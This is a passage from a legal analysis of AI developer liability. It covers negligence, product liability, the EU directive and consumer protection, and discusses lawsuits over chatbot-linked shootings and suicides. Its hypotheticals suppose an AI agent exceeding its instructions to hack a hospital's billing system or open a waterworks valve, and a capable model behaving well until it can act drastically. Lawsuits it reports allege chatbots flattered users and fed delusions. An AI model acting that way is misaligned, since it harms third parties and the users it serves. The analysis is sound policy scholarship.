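Plaintiffs can also use a company's violation of a statute to help prove negligence. In many states, a company that breaks a safety statute without excuse is automatically negligent towards the people the statute protects if they suffer the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, a rule called negligence per se. Other states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence, or as creating a presumption that the company may rebut. The new frontier AI statutes fit the doctrine awkwardly because they mostly require companies to publish and report information. A developer that never published a required safety framework would have broken the law, but publishing one would not have prevented a shooting. A plaintiff would have a stronger case if the developer failed to report a dangerous incident and a prompt report would have led others to fix the same flaw. A legislature can also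 bar plaintiffs from using a statute this way.

### When a promise creates a duty

A voluntary promise can create a legal duty as well as supply evidence. Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, someone who voluntarily takes on a task to protect others must do it with reasonable care. The classic example is *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955). The Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse, but the Supreme Court held that once it had led sailors to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep it working.

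Most states follow the American Law Institute's version of the rule. A person who undertakes to protect third parties and does it carelessly is liable for their physical injuries if one of these is true:

- the carelessness increased the risk,
- the person had taken over a duty that somebody else owed to the victims, or
- the harm happened because somebody relied on the undertaking.

Joshi pleads a version of this, describing the OpenAI Foundation's founding mission, to benefit "all of humanity", as a voluntary undertaking to protect the public from dangers that ChatGPT creates. This is probably one of her weaker arguments. A mission statement is very different from operating a lighthouse, and unless she can meet one of the other two conditions, she has to show that her husband had heard of it. Courts also disagree about whether a promise alone counts as an undertaking.

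Negligence law is a better fit for the outside auditors that six companies have agreed to hire under the White House Accord. An auditor would be doing a specific job, partly to protect the public. If it carelessly passed a broken control, and the company skipped its own checks because it relied on the audit, a person injured as a result could plausibly sue the auditor as well as the company.

A company can normally end an undertaking, provided it does not leave people worse off than if it had never started. A duty based only on a promise is therefore not durable. The company can end it for the future, though it still covers injuries from the period when the promise was in force.

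### Harm done by a user

The claims against OpenAI concern a shooting that someone else committed. American courts have long been reluctant to make one person responsible for another's crime, and people generally have no duty to control a third party, or to warn others about one, without a special relationship. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens a particular person must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

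OpenAI relies on the general rule. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the university shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

The plaintiffs respond that the case concerns OpenAI's own conduct. They argue that the company built and sold something that helped to plan a murder, which is different from a bystander keeping quiet. Florida law gives them some support, since the state's Supreme Court held in 1992 that a defendant whose activity creates a foreseeable zone of risk owes care to the people inside it. Joshi's complaint uses similar language and alleges that the conversations, taken together, would have alerted "any thinking human". As far as the complaint shows, no human read them.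 But in negligence a company is responsible for what it should have known as well as what it knew, so the argument depends on whether reasonable care required somebody to read the conversations.

The plaintiffs can establish a duty fairly easily if the judge accepts their description of the case as one about product design, because companies owe care in how they design what they sell. If the judge instead sees a failure to warn, the plaintiffs need an exception like the one in *Tarasoff*, which involved a therapist, and a chatbot company is a poor match for that role.

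OpenAI can less easily deny knowledge in another group of suits. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had flagged and banned her account in June 2025 after she described gun violence several times. Employees discussed calling the police, but the company decided against it. Victims and their families sued in the United States, and OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026).

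A less redacted version became public on 7 December. In it, OpenAI denies having a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI adds that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Those figures support OpenAI on breach but count against it on foreseeability, since a careful company might look at a user whom its system has refused so often.

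The ban does not make this a straightforward undertaking case either. OpenAI had started a task that protects the public, but the plaintiffs would have to show that its monitoring left the victims worse off than no monitoring would have, or that somebody relied on it. The police could hardly have relied on a review they did not know about.

No ruling on the motions in either group of cases had been reported by early December 2026. In the latest reported step in the Florida litigation, a widow argues that free speech does not shield OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The same defence arises in product liability. Meanwhile, more plaintiffs have sued, including Elizabeth Mall, who filed *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* in July, and Reese Gourley, a survivor of the shooting, who sued in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against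 Open AI*). Before the latest Tumbler Ridge filings, NPR had counted more than 30 suits against AI companies over harm involving chatbot users (OPB, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

Few of those suits have produced a decision on duty. Courthouse News reports that Judge Richard Seeborg allowed a federal suit over a murder-suicide to continue, but the question was whether it had to wait for a parallel case in state court. The nearest thing to a precedent is a May 2025 order in which Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, let a mother's claims over her son's suicide go forward against Character.AI, a chatbot company. According to the slides in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company had argued that she alleged no "cognizable legal duty". The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the mother, celebrated the order in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!*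 (2025). The order is useful to the shooting victims but limited, because it came at an early stage of the case and the person who died was the user.

### A break-in that injures nobody

Suppose a company's AI agent, told to gather data, breaks into a hospital group's billing system. Nobody is hurt and no machine is damaged, but the hospital group spends $5 million on investigators and loses some business while its system is offline.

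*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a "responsibility gap" in criminal law, which arises when an agent goes beyond its instructions and commits a crime that neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. Negligence law is more favourable to victims because it does not require intent, and only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. Since models have already hacked into other organisations' systems, a developer would have trouble arguing that another such case was unforeseeable.

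The hospital group's main problem is the fourth element, damage. Under the economic loss rule, a plaintiff generally cannot recover in negligence for a financial loss that involves no injury to a person or property. Courts adopted the rule because financial effects spread without an obvious stopping point. In 2015, a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses could not recover the lost income in negligence.

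There are ways round the rule, and they vary by state:

- If the agent destroyed data, the hospital group could argue that data is property. Courts disagree about that.
- If the group was the developer's customer, it could sue on the contract, though the contract will often limit what it can recover.
- Some states recognise exceptions or have narrowed the rule. Florida's Supreme Court confined it to product liability in 2013, and Pennsylvania's held in 2018 that employees could sue their employer in negligence over stolen personal data.

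The federal computer crime statute allows some civil suits, but it covers intentional intrusion and expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software. OpenAI made a related argument about duty in a dispute involving open-source licences, telling a California court that the plaintiffs had to identify a duty independent of any contract (2023 brief, reproduced by HackerNoon, 2023).

This gap matters more for AI safety than the $5 million does. If an agent escapes its limits without injuring anyone, a regulator would want to act on that warning, but negligence law may not give anyone a claim.

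### When the damage exceeds what the company has

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it might owe. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and insurance, and its next model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected cost is $5 billion to society (1 per cent of $500 billion) but only $0.2 billion to the company (1 per cent of $20 billion). If a safeguard that removed the risk cost $1 billion, society would want the company to buy it, but a company that considered only its own liability would not.

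The example may be too harsh on the biggest developers. Joshi's complaint puts OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 at $852 billion, all of which shareholders stand to lose. A company worth more than the damage can sell shares to pay for it, but a valuation is mostly a guess about future profits, which would probably collapse after a disaster large enough to need the money. A victim also needs a judgment against an entity that holds assets, and Joshi had to name eleven OpenAI entities as defendants. No company could pay for the very worst outcomes, and there might be no court left to sue in.

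In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning money beyond the plaintiff's loss, when a company's model causes a smaller harm that could have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, while it still has the money.

In the example, the company's liability falls $4.8 billion short of the social cost. If the same carelessness also led, on average, to four smaller accidents, an extra $1.2 billion in damages for each would close the gap. If it led to only one, the extra award would have to be $4.8 billion. If there were only a one in ten chance of a smaller accident, the extra award would have to be $48 billion, and the company would again be judgment-proof. So the proposal works only if several lesser accidents usually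 come before a catastrophe. That seems plausible for misuse and for careless agents, but it is much less clear for a capable system that behaves well until it has a chance to do something drastic, which is one of the cases Weil's readers worry about most.

Current law is also an obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for recklessness or worse, a requirement Weil would drop for these cases. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive awards above nine times the compensation will rarely satisfy the Constitution. A $1.2 billion punitive award for an accident with $100 million of ordinary damages would exceed that ratio. In 2007 the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times compensation. A near miss like the hospital break-in might not support any claim to which punitive damages could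 be added. The award would also depend on the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and each side's expert would give the jury a different estimate.

Chen et al. model liability for AI products and find that making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can leave society better off, even when it reduces research spending. They also find that liability cannot get companies to do enough research into reducing extreme risks, and that regulation limiting those risks can do better.

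The other common answer is insurance, which Weil would make compulsory for dangerous systems. If a statute required the company in the example to carry another $80 billion of cover, the insurer would face an expected loss of $0.8 billion and charge at least that. A developer that could show its model was safer would pay less. The usual example of success is Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, which sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured.

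It is doubtful that AI insurers would behave like that. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects evidence on both sides. Some insurers have enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research. Others have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Insurance also creates moral hazard, because an insured company has less reason to avoid losses. Trout thinks insurers could do the most good on catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, since customers already punish companies for products that fail them. But ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, so he doesn't expect insurers to take on this role unaided. He recommends an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophes, encourages developers to form a specialised insurer, preferably jointly owned, and bars each developer from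 using an insurer that it alone owns.

Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the research. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), which draws on cybersecurity, where insurers have had years to raise standards, with limited success. The comparison is fair because cyber risk also changes quickly and involves deliberate attackers. Trout replies that a single specialised insurer with a few large customers could examine each one closely, which a cyber insurer with thousands of small customers cannot do. Nobody has tried this with AI, and the kind of mandate he wants would need a statute.

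## Product liability for defective design and missing warnings

Under strict product liability, a company has to pay if its product was defective when it left the company and the defect injured someone, however careful the company was. In a negligence case, the jury judges the company's conduct rather than its product, so a company that took reasonable care should win.

California's Supreme Court adopted the modern rule in 1963, after a power tool threw a piece of wood at its user's head, and most other states followed. The judges wanted manufacturers to bear the cost of injuries because customers had little power to protect themselves. The rule is state law and about as durable as negligence, but it is much less clear that it covers a chatbot.

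### Tests for a defect

Strict liability makes a company pay for an injury only if the plaintiff proves the product was defective. A knife maker owes nothing to a cook who cuts a finger, because a knife has to be sharp to be useful. Some defects affect a single item, such as a cracked bottle, but every chatbot user gets much the same model, so the AI cases are about design and warnings.

| Test | What the plaintiff argues | How it might look in a chatbot case |
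|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | The product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect | Parents do not expect a homework helper to discuss suicide with a child |
| Risk against benefit | The design's dangers outweigh its benefits, usually because a safer design was practicable | The company could have cut off conversations about self-harm at little cost |
| Failure to warn | The maker kept quiet about a risk it knew of or could have discovered | Nobody told users that long conversations might feed delusions |

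States differ on which of the two design tests they use. Florida's Supreme Court preferred the consumer expectations test in 2015. Many other states make the plaintiff prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. California allows either test, but limits the consumer expectations test to products that ordinary people can judge from everyday experience. Under its other test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

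Weighing risk against benefit resembles the Hand formula, and the two are close in states that count only foreseeable risks. California, however, lets the jury use hindsight. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a safeguard against a $10 billion loss. Before release, it honestly estimated that the safeguard would cut the chance of the loss by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth $1 million, so it left the safeguard out. If evidence at trial shows that the true figure was 0.05 points, worth $5 million, a California jury could find the design defective even though the developer was not careless.

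Plaintiffs will have some trouble describing a safer design for a language model. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows at a precise level why a generative model makes the choices it does. A lawyer therefore can't point to a faulty line of code, as they could in an ordinary software case.

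I think this difficulty is smaller than it looks, because the safer design can be outside the model. An age check or a filter that ends certain conversations is ordinary software. A less flattering version of the model itself also existed, since OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. OpenAI could answer that a more guarded chatbot is less useful to the many millions of people who never come to harm, and the jury would have to weigh that.

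A failure-to-warn claim is easier to make than a defective design claim, since adding a warning costs almost nothing. The plaintiff must still show that a warning would have changed what happened. Warnings also mostly protect the product's users and do little for anyone a user attacks.

### Product, service or speech

Strict liability traditionally applies to goods. Someone injured by a service provider, such as a doctor or hairdresser, has to prove carelessness. Courts have also refused to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book, in a case brought by two people who needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia. But the judges distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job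 might also be a product.

A chatbot resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart. OpenAI's filings in the California litigation call ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to National Law Review. If a court accepted that framing, the strict liability claims would end, but a company that provides a service carelessly is still liable in negligence. A companion article, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), therefore goes too far in saying the framing would be dispositive.

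The social media cases show how this can happen. In October 2023, Los Angeles judge Carolyn Kuhl threw out the product liability claims against several platforms but let the negligence claim against all of them proceed, according to a later ruling in the same litigation, *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). In March 2023, another California state judge had decided that Facebook was more like a service than a product. A federal judge in California hearing similar claims looked at the platforms feature by feature and allowed some product claims to proceed.

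None of these rulings binds the judges in the AI cases, though the two state decisions are unfavorable for people suing OpenAI in California's courts. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI's own system generates ChatGPT's answers, whereas harmful material on social media usually comes from other users.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first important AI ruling came from Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversation with Character.AI chatbots, mainly ones imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*. Judge Anne Conway's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), discussed earlier for its ruling on duty, also dealt with the product question. Because she was deciding a motion to dismiss, she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and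 she did not find that the app caused the boy's death.

Conway separated complaints about content from complaints about design. The sexual conversations and the chatbots' remarks about suicide were content. The design complaints were that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had its characters stutter and hesitate like people. She held that the app was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Her precedents included a 2022 Florida ruling that Lyft's app was a product, in a suit by someone hit by a driver whom the app had allegedly distracted.

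The failure-to-warn claim also survived. The defendants objected that Garcia had not shown she monitored her son's use of technology or read software warnings. Conway found no authority requiring a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings, and accepted as sufficient Garcia's statement that she would have stopped him using the app if she had known the danger.

Internet law scholar Eric Goldman criticizes the distinction in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that intangible things are never products, and that nobody can discuss defects in an app without discussing what the app expresses. He is right about some of the features. A chatbot's stutter consists of words, so it is hard to see how a court could order the company to remove it without controlling what the chatbot writes. But I think the distinction still holds for a missing age check or report button.

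The part of the order about Google, which neither made nor distributed the app, may matter most to frontier developers. Conway allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component manufacturer, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its technology and helped substantially to build its models into the app. Goldman fears that anyone who supplies a model for other companies' products could become strictly liable for what those products do.

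Conway wrote in her order that Google would not count as a component supplier if Character.AI had only used technology like what Google had made public. Her reasoning fits a developer that helps a customer build its model into a product. Applying it to a developer that only sells access would extend it, though perhaps not by much, since a component maker is also liable when the component itself is defective.

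No higher court reviewed these rulings. Conway declined in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed "in principle" to settle several such suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Conway's court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

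Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which advises companies, describes the product question as still open after *Garcia*. It remains open for other courts because one trial judge's order doesn't bind them. Companies can also keep it open by settling cases they expect to lose.

### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The largest group of AI injury suits is in California. Seven plaintiffs or families sued OpenAI in state courts in November 2025, and their lawyers asked for one judge to manage the cases together. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026 in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which created the proceeding JCCP 5431. It covers twelve cases. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) counts ten in the initial batch that the state's Judicial Council approved in March.

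OpenAI supported the request. Two plaintiffs opposed it, including the father in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the earliest suits. Coordination saves a defendant from arguing the same point before several judges who may disagree, but a plaintiff whose case is well advanced may have to wait for the other cases.

Murphy decided only that the cases belonged together. He stayed them until a trial judge was assigned, including any further proceedings on whether the complaints were legally sufficient, and set no trial date. In late May, the second National Law Review article still listed four unresolved threshold questions: whether a chatbot is a product, whether each of two federal defences applies, and whether design defect law works for language models.

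The claims about ChatGPT's design therefore remain allegations. The plaintiffs say OpenAI built it to create dependency, with a memory that stored intimate details, human-sounding empathy, a tendency to agree with users, and prompts that kept conversations going. They also say the company did not test it adequately for safety and gave no warnings. In one of the twelve cases, *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 23-year-old man allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

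In October, the litigation organisation Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco, and the organisation expects them to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week, mostly over its claims about safety.

In a later case that will test the limits of the theory, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The alleged fault is bad information, so this suit is much closer to the mushroom encyclopedia case than to one over a missing age check. However, the encyclopedia was written for general readers, while ChatGPT allegedly wrote the schedule for one particular person.

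### The murder-suicide suits

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The bank handling Adams's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and its case is among the twelve in San Francisco. The representative of Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court. According to that complaint, ChatGPT told him that he was not crazy and that people had put computer chips in his brain, and eventually convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him.

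On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case continue alongside the state one, reasoning that a design that fails to guard against harm to other people may raise different issues from one that encourages self-harm (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, 2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it was defective.

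The claim by Adams's estate is more relevant to AI safety because it doesn't depend on her having used ChatGPT. Strict liability has protected bystanders in California since 1969, and the Florida precedents that Conway cited also extend it to foreseeable bystanders. A plaintiff like her estate can therefore avoid part of the argument over whether a company must protect strangers from its customers. The estate still has to prove that a defect caused the death, and a court may treat the killer's decision as the real cause. Its design claim is probably stronger than any warning claim, since a man with those delusions might well have ignored a warning.

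### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason people can't sue Facebook over a user's post. It fits chatbots badly because it doesn't cover material that the company itself helped to create. A developer can argue that its model only recombines other people's writing in response to a user's prompt. That argument might work when a chatbot quotes a web page, but a sentence the model composed is hard to describe as someone else's.

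Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have already rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, but the clearest rulings are about social media, and the defendants in *Garcia* relied mainly on other arguments. In November 2025, Judge Kuhl rejected the defence for a second time and sent three social media cases to trial, according to Atkins (2025), in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*. If the defence fails for platforms that host other people's posts, it ought to be weaker still for companies whose software writes the text, but an appeals court could disagree on both points.

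The First Amendment is the more serious defence. It restricts the government, but the Supreme Court held in 1964 that it also limits private damages suits, because a court order to pay damages for speech is government action. Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had relied on analogies with video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are expressive. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when an AI tool decides what to remove from a website.

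FIRE, a free speech group, calls the speech analysis in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* cursory and says the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. Goldman thinks the ruling is plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. I expect higher courts to protect at least some chatbot output, if only because readers have First Amendment rights too. Conway left open the possibility of changing her mind, but the case settled before she had to revisit the ruling.

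Free speech protection would not defeat every claim, though. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which a murderer had followed closely. For the purposes of the case, the publisher had conceded that it intended to help criminals, which no AI company will concede. Goldman also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the government can't constitutionally require them. A month after Conway's order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That decision doesn't cover general chatbots, but it makes it hard to argue that the government can never require age checks.

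Claims about a chatbot's features will probably survive more easily than claims about what it wrote. That would be a mixed outcome for AI safety, because many of the most important safeguards, such as refusing to explain how to culture a pathogen, control what the model writes.

### From one conversation to large-scale harm

Each case above concerns one person's conversations and the deaths or mental illness that allegedly followed. The cases may establish that an AI system can be a product and that a company must warn of known risks. Plaintiffs could use those rulings after a larger disaster, but several other questions would remain.

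Suppose a terrorist uses a model to plan an attack on a water supply. Product liability law expects makers to allow for foreseeable misuse, but courts have generally refused to find a gun defective just because a criminal used it. Congress went further in 2005 and barred most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products. The developer would also invoke the First Amendment, since its model supplied information. The victims' best argument would be that other models refused the same request, which is evidence that a safer design existed.

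An AI agent that opens a valve at the waterworks on its own is an easier case for strict liability. The harm comes directly from what the software did, as with a faulty control system, and not from a person acting on an idea. Agents have begun to appear in the litigation, so far in the attorneys general's complaints. Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa's complaint has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of agents. If an agent causes only financial loss, like the one that broke into the hospital group's billing system, strict liability usually helps the plaintiff no more than negligence does.

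Strict product liability also applies only to products that a company has put on the market. If a developer uses a dangerous model only internally and the model escapes or an employee misuses it, the victims would generally have to rely on negligence or on the strict liability that some courts impose for abnormally dangerous activities like blasting. This gap matters because the leading developers use their strongest models internally before release.

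The consumer expectations test may also weaken over time. Once everybody knows that chatbots flatter people and make mistakes, a company can argue that an ordinary user would expect this behavior.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, settled the product question in Europe by defining software as a product. Its preamble includes AI systems and software that people use over the internet. It also excludes information, so Europeans will still argue over cases like the mushroom encyclopedia, where the harm came from information. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

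A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after its release. Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the destruction of personal data. Companies can't contract out of liability, and their liability is uncapped.

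The rules on proof give the most help to someone suing an AI company. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court must presume what the claimant has shown to be likely. The preamble gives AI as an example, where claimants should not have to explain how the system works. The company can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, which may matter a good deal for a model with a capability that no test had revealed. States may remove that defence in some circumstances.

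The directive binds states, and each must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a state is late, its residents generally can't sue a company under the directive. The state's old law, based on a 1985 directive that was unclear about software, applies in the meantime.

The new rules also cover only products placed on the market after 9 December. A chatbot already on sale by then stays under the old rules until its maker substantially modifies it, and lawyers will surely dispute which model updates count as substantial. The directive would not help the hospital group either, because only natural persons can claim and the group's main loss was financial.

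Once in national law, these duties are hard to withdraw. A single member state can't return to weaker rules without breaching EU law, and changing the directive takes a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and the member states' governments. Proposals that haven't passed lack this protection. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a companion directive on AI and negligence it had proposed in 2022.

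### The AI LEAD Act

A bill in the US Senate would settle the product question in a similar way. Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective design, missing warnings and broken express warranties. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue, so enforcement would not depend on one federal agency. States could keep their own stronger laws.

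The bill would leave the First Amendment defence in place, because Congress can't remove it by statute. It covers harm that has already happened and requires no testing or reporting in advance. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee when it was introduced. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless both houses pass it before 3 January 2027.

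## Consumer protection and the enforcement of safety promises

Negligence and product liability compensate people after an injury. Consumer protection law can apply earlier, because a company breaks it by misleading its customers, whether or not anyone gets hurt. It is also the law most likely to make a voluntary commitment enforceable. No American law required developers to promise in 2023 that they would test their models, but a developer that tells the public it tests them is describing its product, and selling a product under a false description is a deceptive trade practice.

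The FTC developed this approach with privacy policies. In the late 1990s websites began posting policies that few laws required, and the agency sued companies that broke them. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 FTC order, which grew out of broken privacy promises. Safety frameworks are now in much the same position as early privacy policies.

### Deception and unfairness under section 5

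Section 5 of the FTC Act has one test for deceptive practices and another for unfair ones.

A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anybody lost money, and it presumes that an explicit claim is material.

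A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions, which Congress wrote into the Act in 1994:

- it causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to,
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

A company can be liable for an unfair practice even if it promised nothing. The closest precedent for AI safety concerns the hotel group Wyndham. Hackers broke into its computers three times and took payment details of more than 619,000 customers, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that weak cybersecurity could be an unfair practice. By the same reasoning, releasing a dangerous model without testing it might also be unfair. But in 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory, LabMD, to run a "reasonably designed" security programme, as too vague to enforce. An order requiring a developer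 to test its models adequately could fail in the same way, so the FTC would probably have to specify the tests.

Only the FTC can sue under section 5, and its remedies are limited. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering customers' money. It usually obtains an order instead, and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks that order.

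### The state statutes

Every state bans deceptive practices, and most also ban unfair ones. State attorneys general can enforce these UDAP (unfair or deceptive acts or practices) laws without federal permission, and customers can sue under most of them. In one private case, a federal magistrate judge in California found Anthropic's advertising of the usage limits on its expensive Claude plans "plausibly misleading" and let the case go forward, according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*.

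Many state statutes allow fines for a first violation. Florida's allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a company acts wilfully if it should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. In its case against TikTok, Iowa is seeking up to $40,000 per violation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Iowa Attorney General announced first amended petition against TikTok* (2026).

Federal interpretation can still affect how state courts apply these laws. Florida's statute requires courts to give great weight to how the FTC and the federal courts interpret section 5, and several other states have similar wording. If the FTC read section 5 narrowly for AI, as it might in carrying out Executive Order 14365, it could influence state judges without any change to state law, though the judges would still decide for themselves.

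The defences that complicate injury claims against chatbot companies are weaker against claims over false safety promises. Section 230 covers only information provided by others, not a company's own statements about its testing. The First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising, so a developer would have to argue that its safety framework is a contribution to public debate. Nike made a similar argument about press releases and letters denying that its suppliers mistreated their workers. In 2002, California's Supreme Court held that these were commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without a decision, and Nike settled.

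### A skipped test and a deleted statement

Suppose that on 1 March a developer posts this statement on its website: "We run our full set of safety tests on every model before release." On 1 June it releases a new model without testing whether the model helps people make biological weapons. It deletes the statement on 1 September. From June through August, 50,000 people in Florida each pay $20 a month for the new model.

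Florida's attorney general would first need to find out that the developer had skipped the test. A private plaintiff normally has to sue before getting internal documents, but an attorney general can usually demand them during an investigation.

The sentence would then be easy to prove false, since it covered "every model". The developer's best defence would be that the sentence wasn't material, because people subscribe for help with homework and email, and few of them have ever thought about biological weapons tests. The state would answer that the developer put the sentence on its website for a reason, and that the law presumes explicit claims are material.

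If the state won, refunds would come to at most $3 million (50,000 × $20 × 3). The penalties would depend on how the court counted violations. The maximum is $10,000 if the web page is one violation and $500 million if each subscriber is one. Courts have a lot of discretion and would probably choose an amount well inside that range.

| Period | What was happening | What the state can do after the deletion |
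|---|---|---|
| 1 March to 31 May | The sentence was true | Nothing, unless the developer already planned to skip tests |
| 1 June to 31 August | The developer sold the model under a false claim | Seek refunds and penalties, generally for four years |
| From 1 September | The developer no longer makes the claim | Little under deception law, though an unfairness claim is possible |

Deleting the promise therefore ends it for the future but does not undo the sales made while it was false. A developer that deletes a false claim without telling the subscribers who relied on it may also still be misleading them. This would follow the logic of a 2004 case in which the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, with renting out customers' data after promising not to, and with applying a later, looser privacy policy to data it already held.

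A court that finds a developer's safety claim deceptive will normally order the developer to stop deceiving people. The developer can comply by running the tests it claimed to run or by dropping the claim, and dropping the claim is much cheaper.

### Promises too vague to break

Courts don't treat a seller's boast as deceptive if it is puffery, meaning that no reasonable buyer would take it as a factual claim. "Safety is our priority" is probably puffery, but "we test every model before release" is a claim that evidence can disprove.

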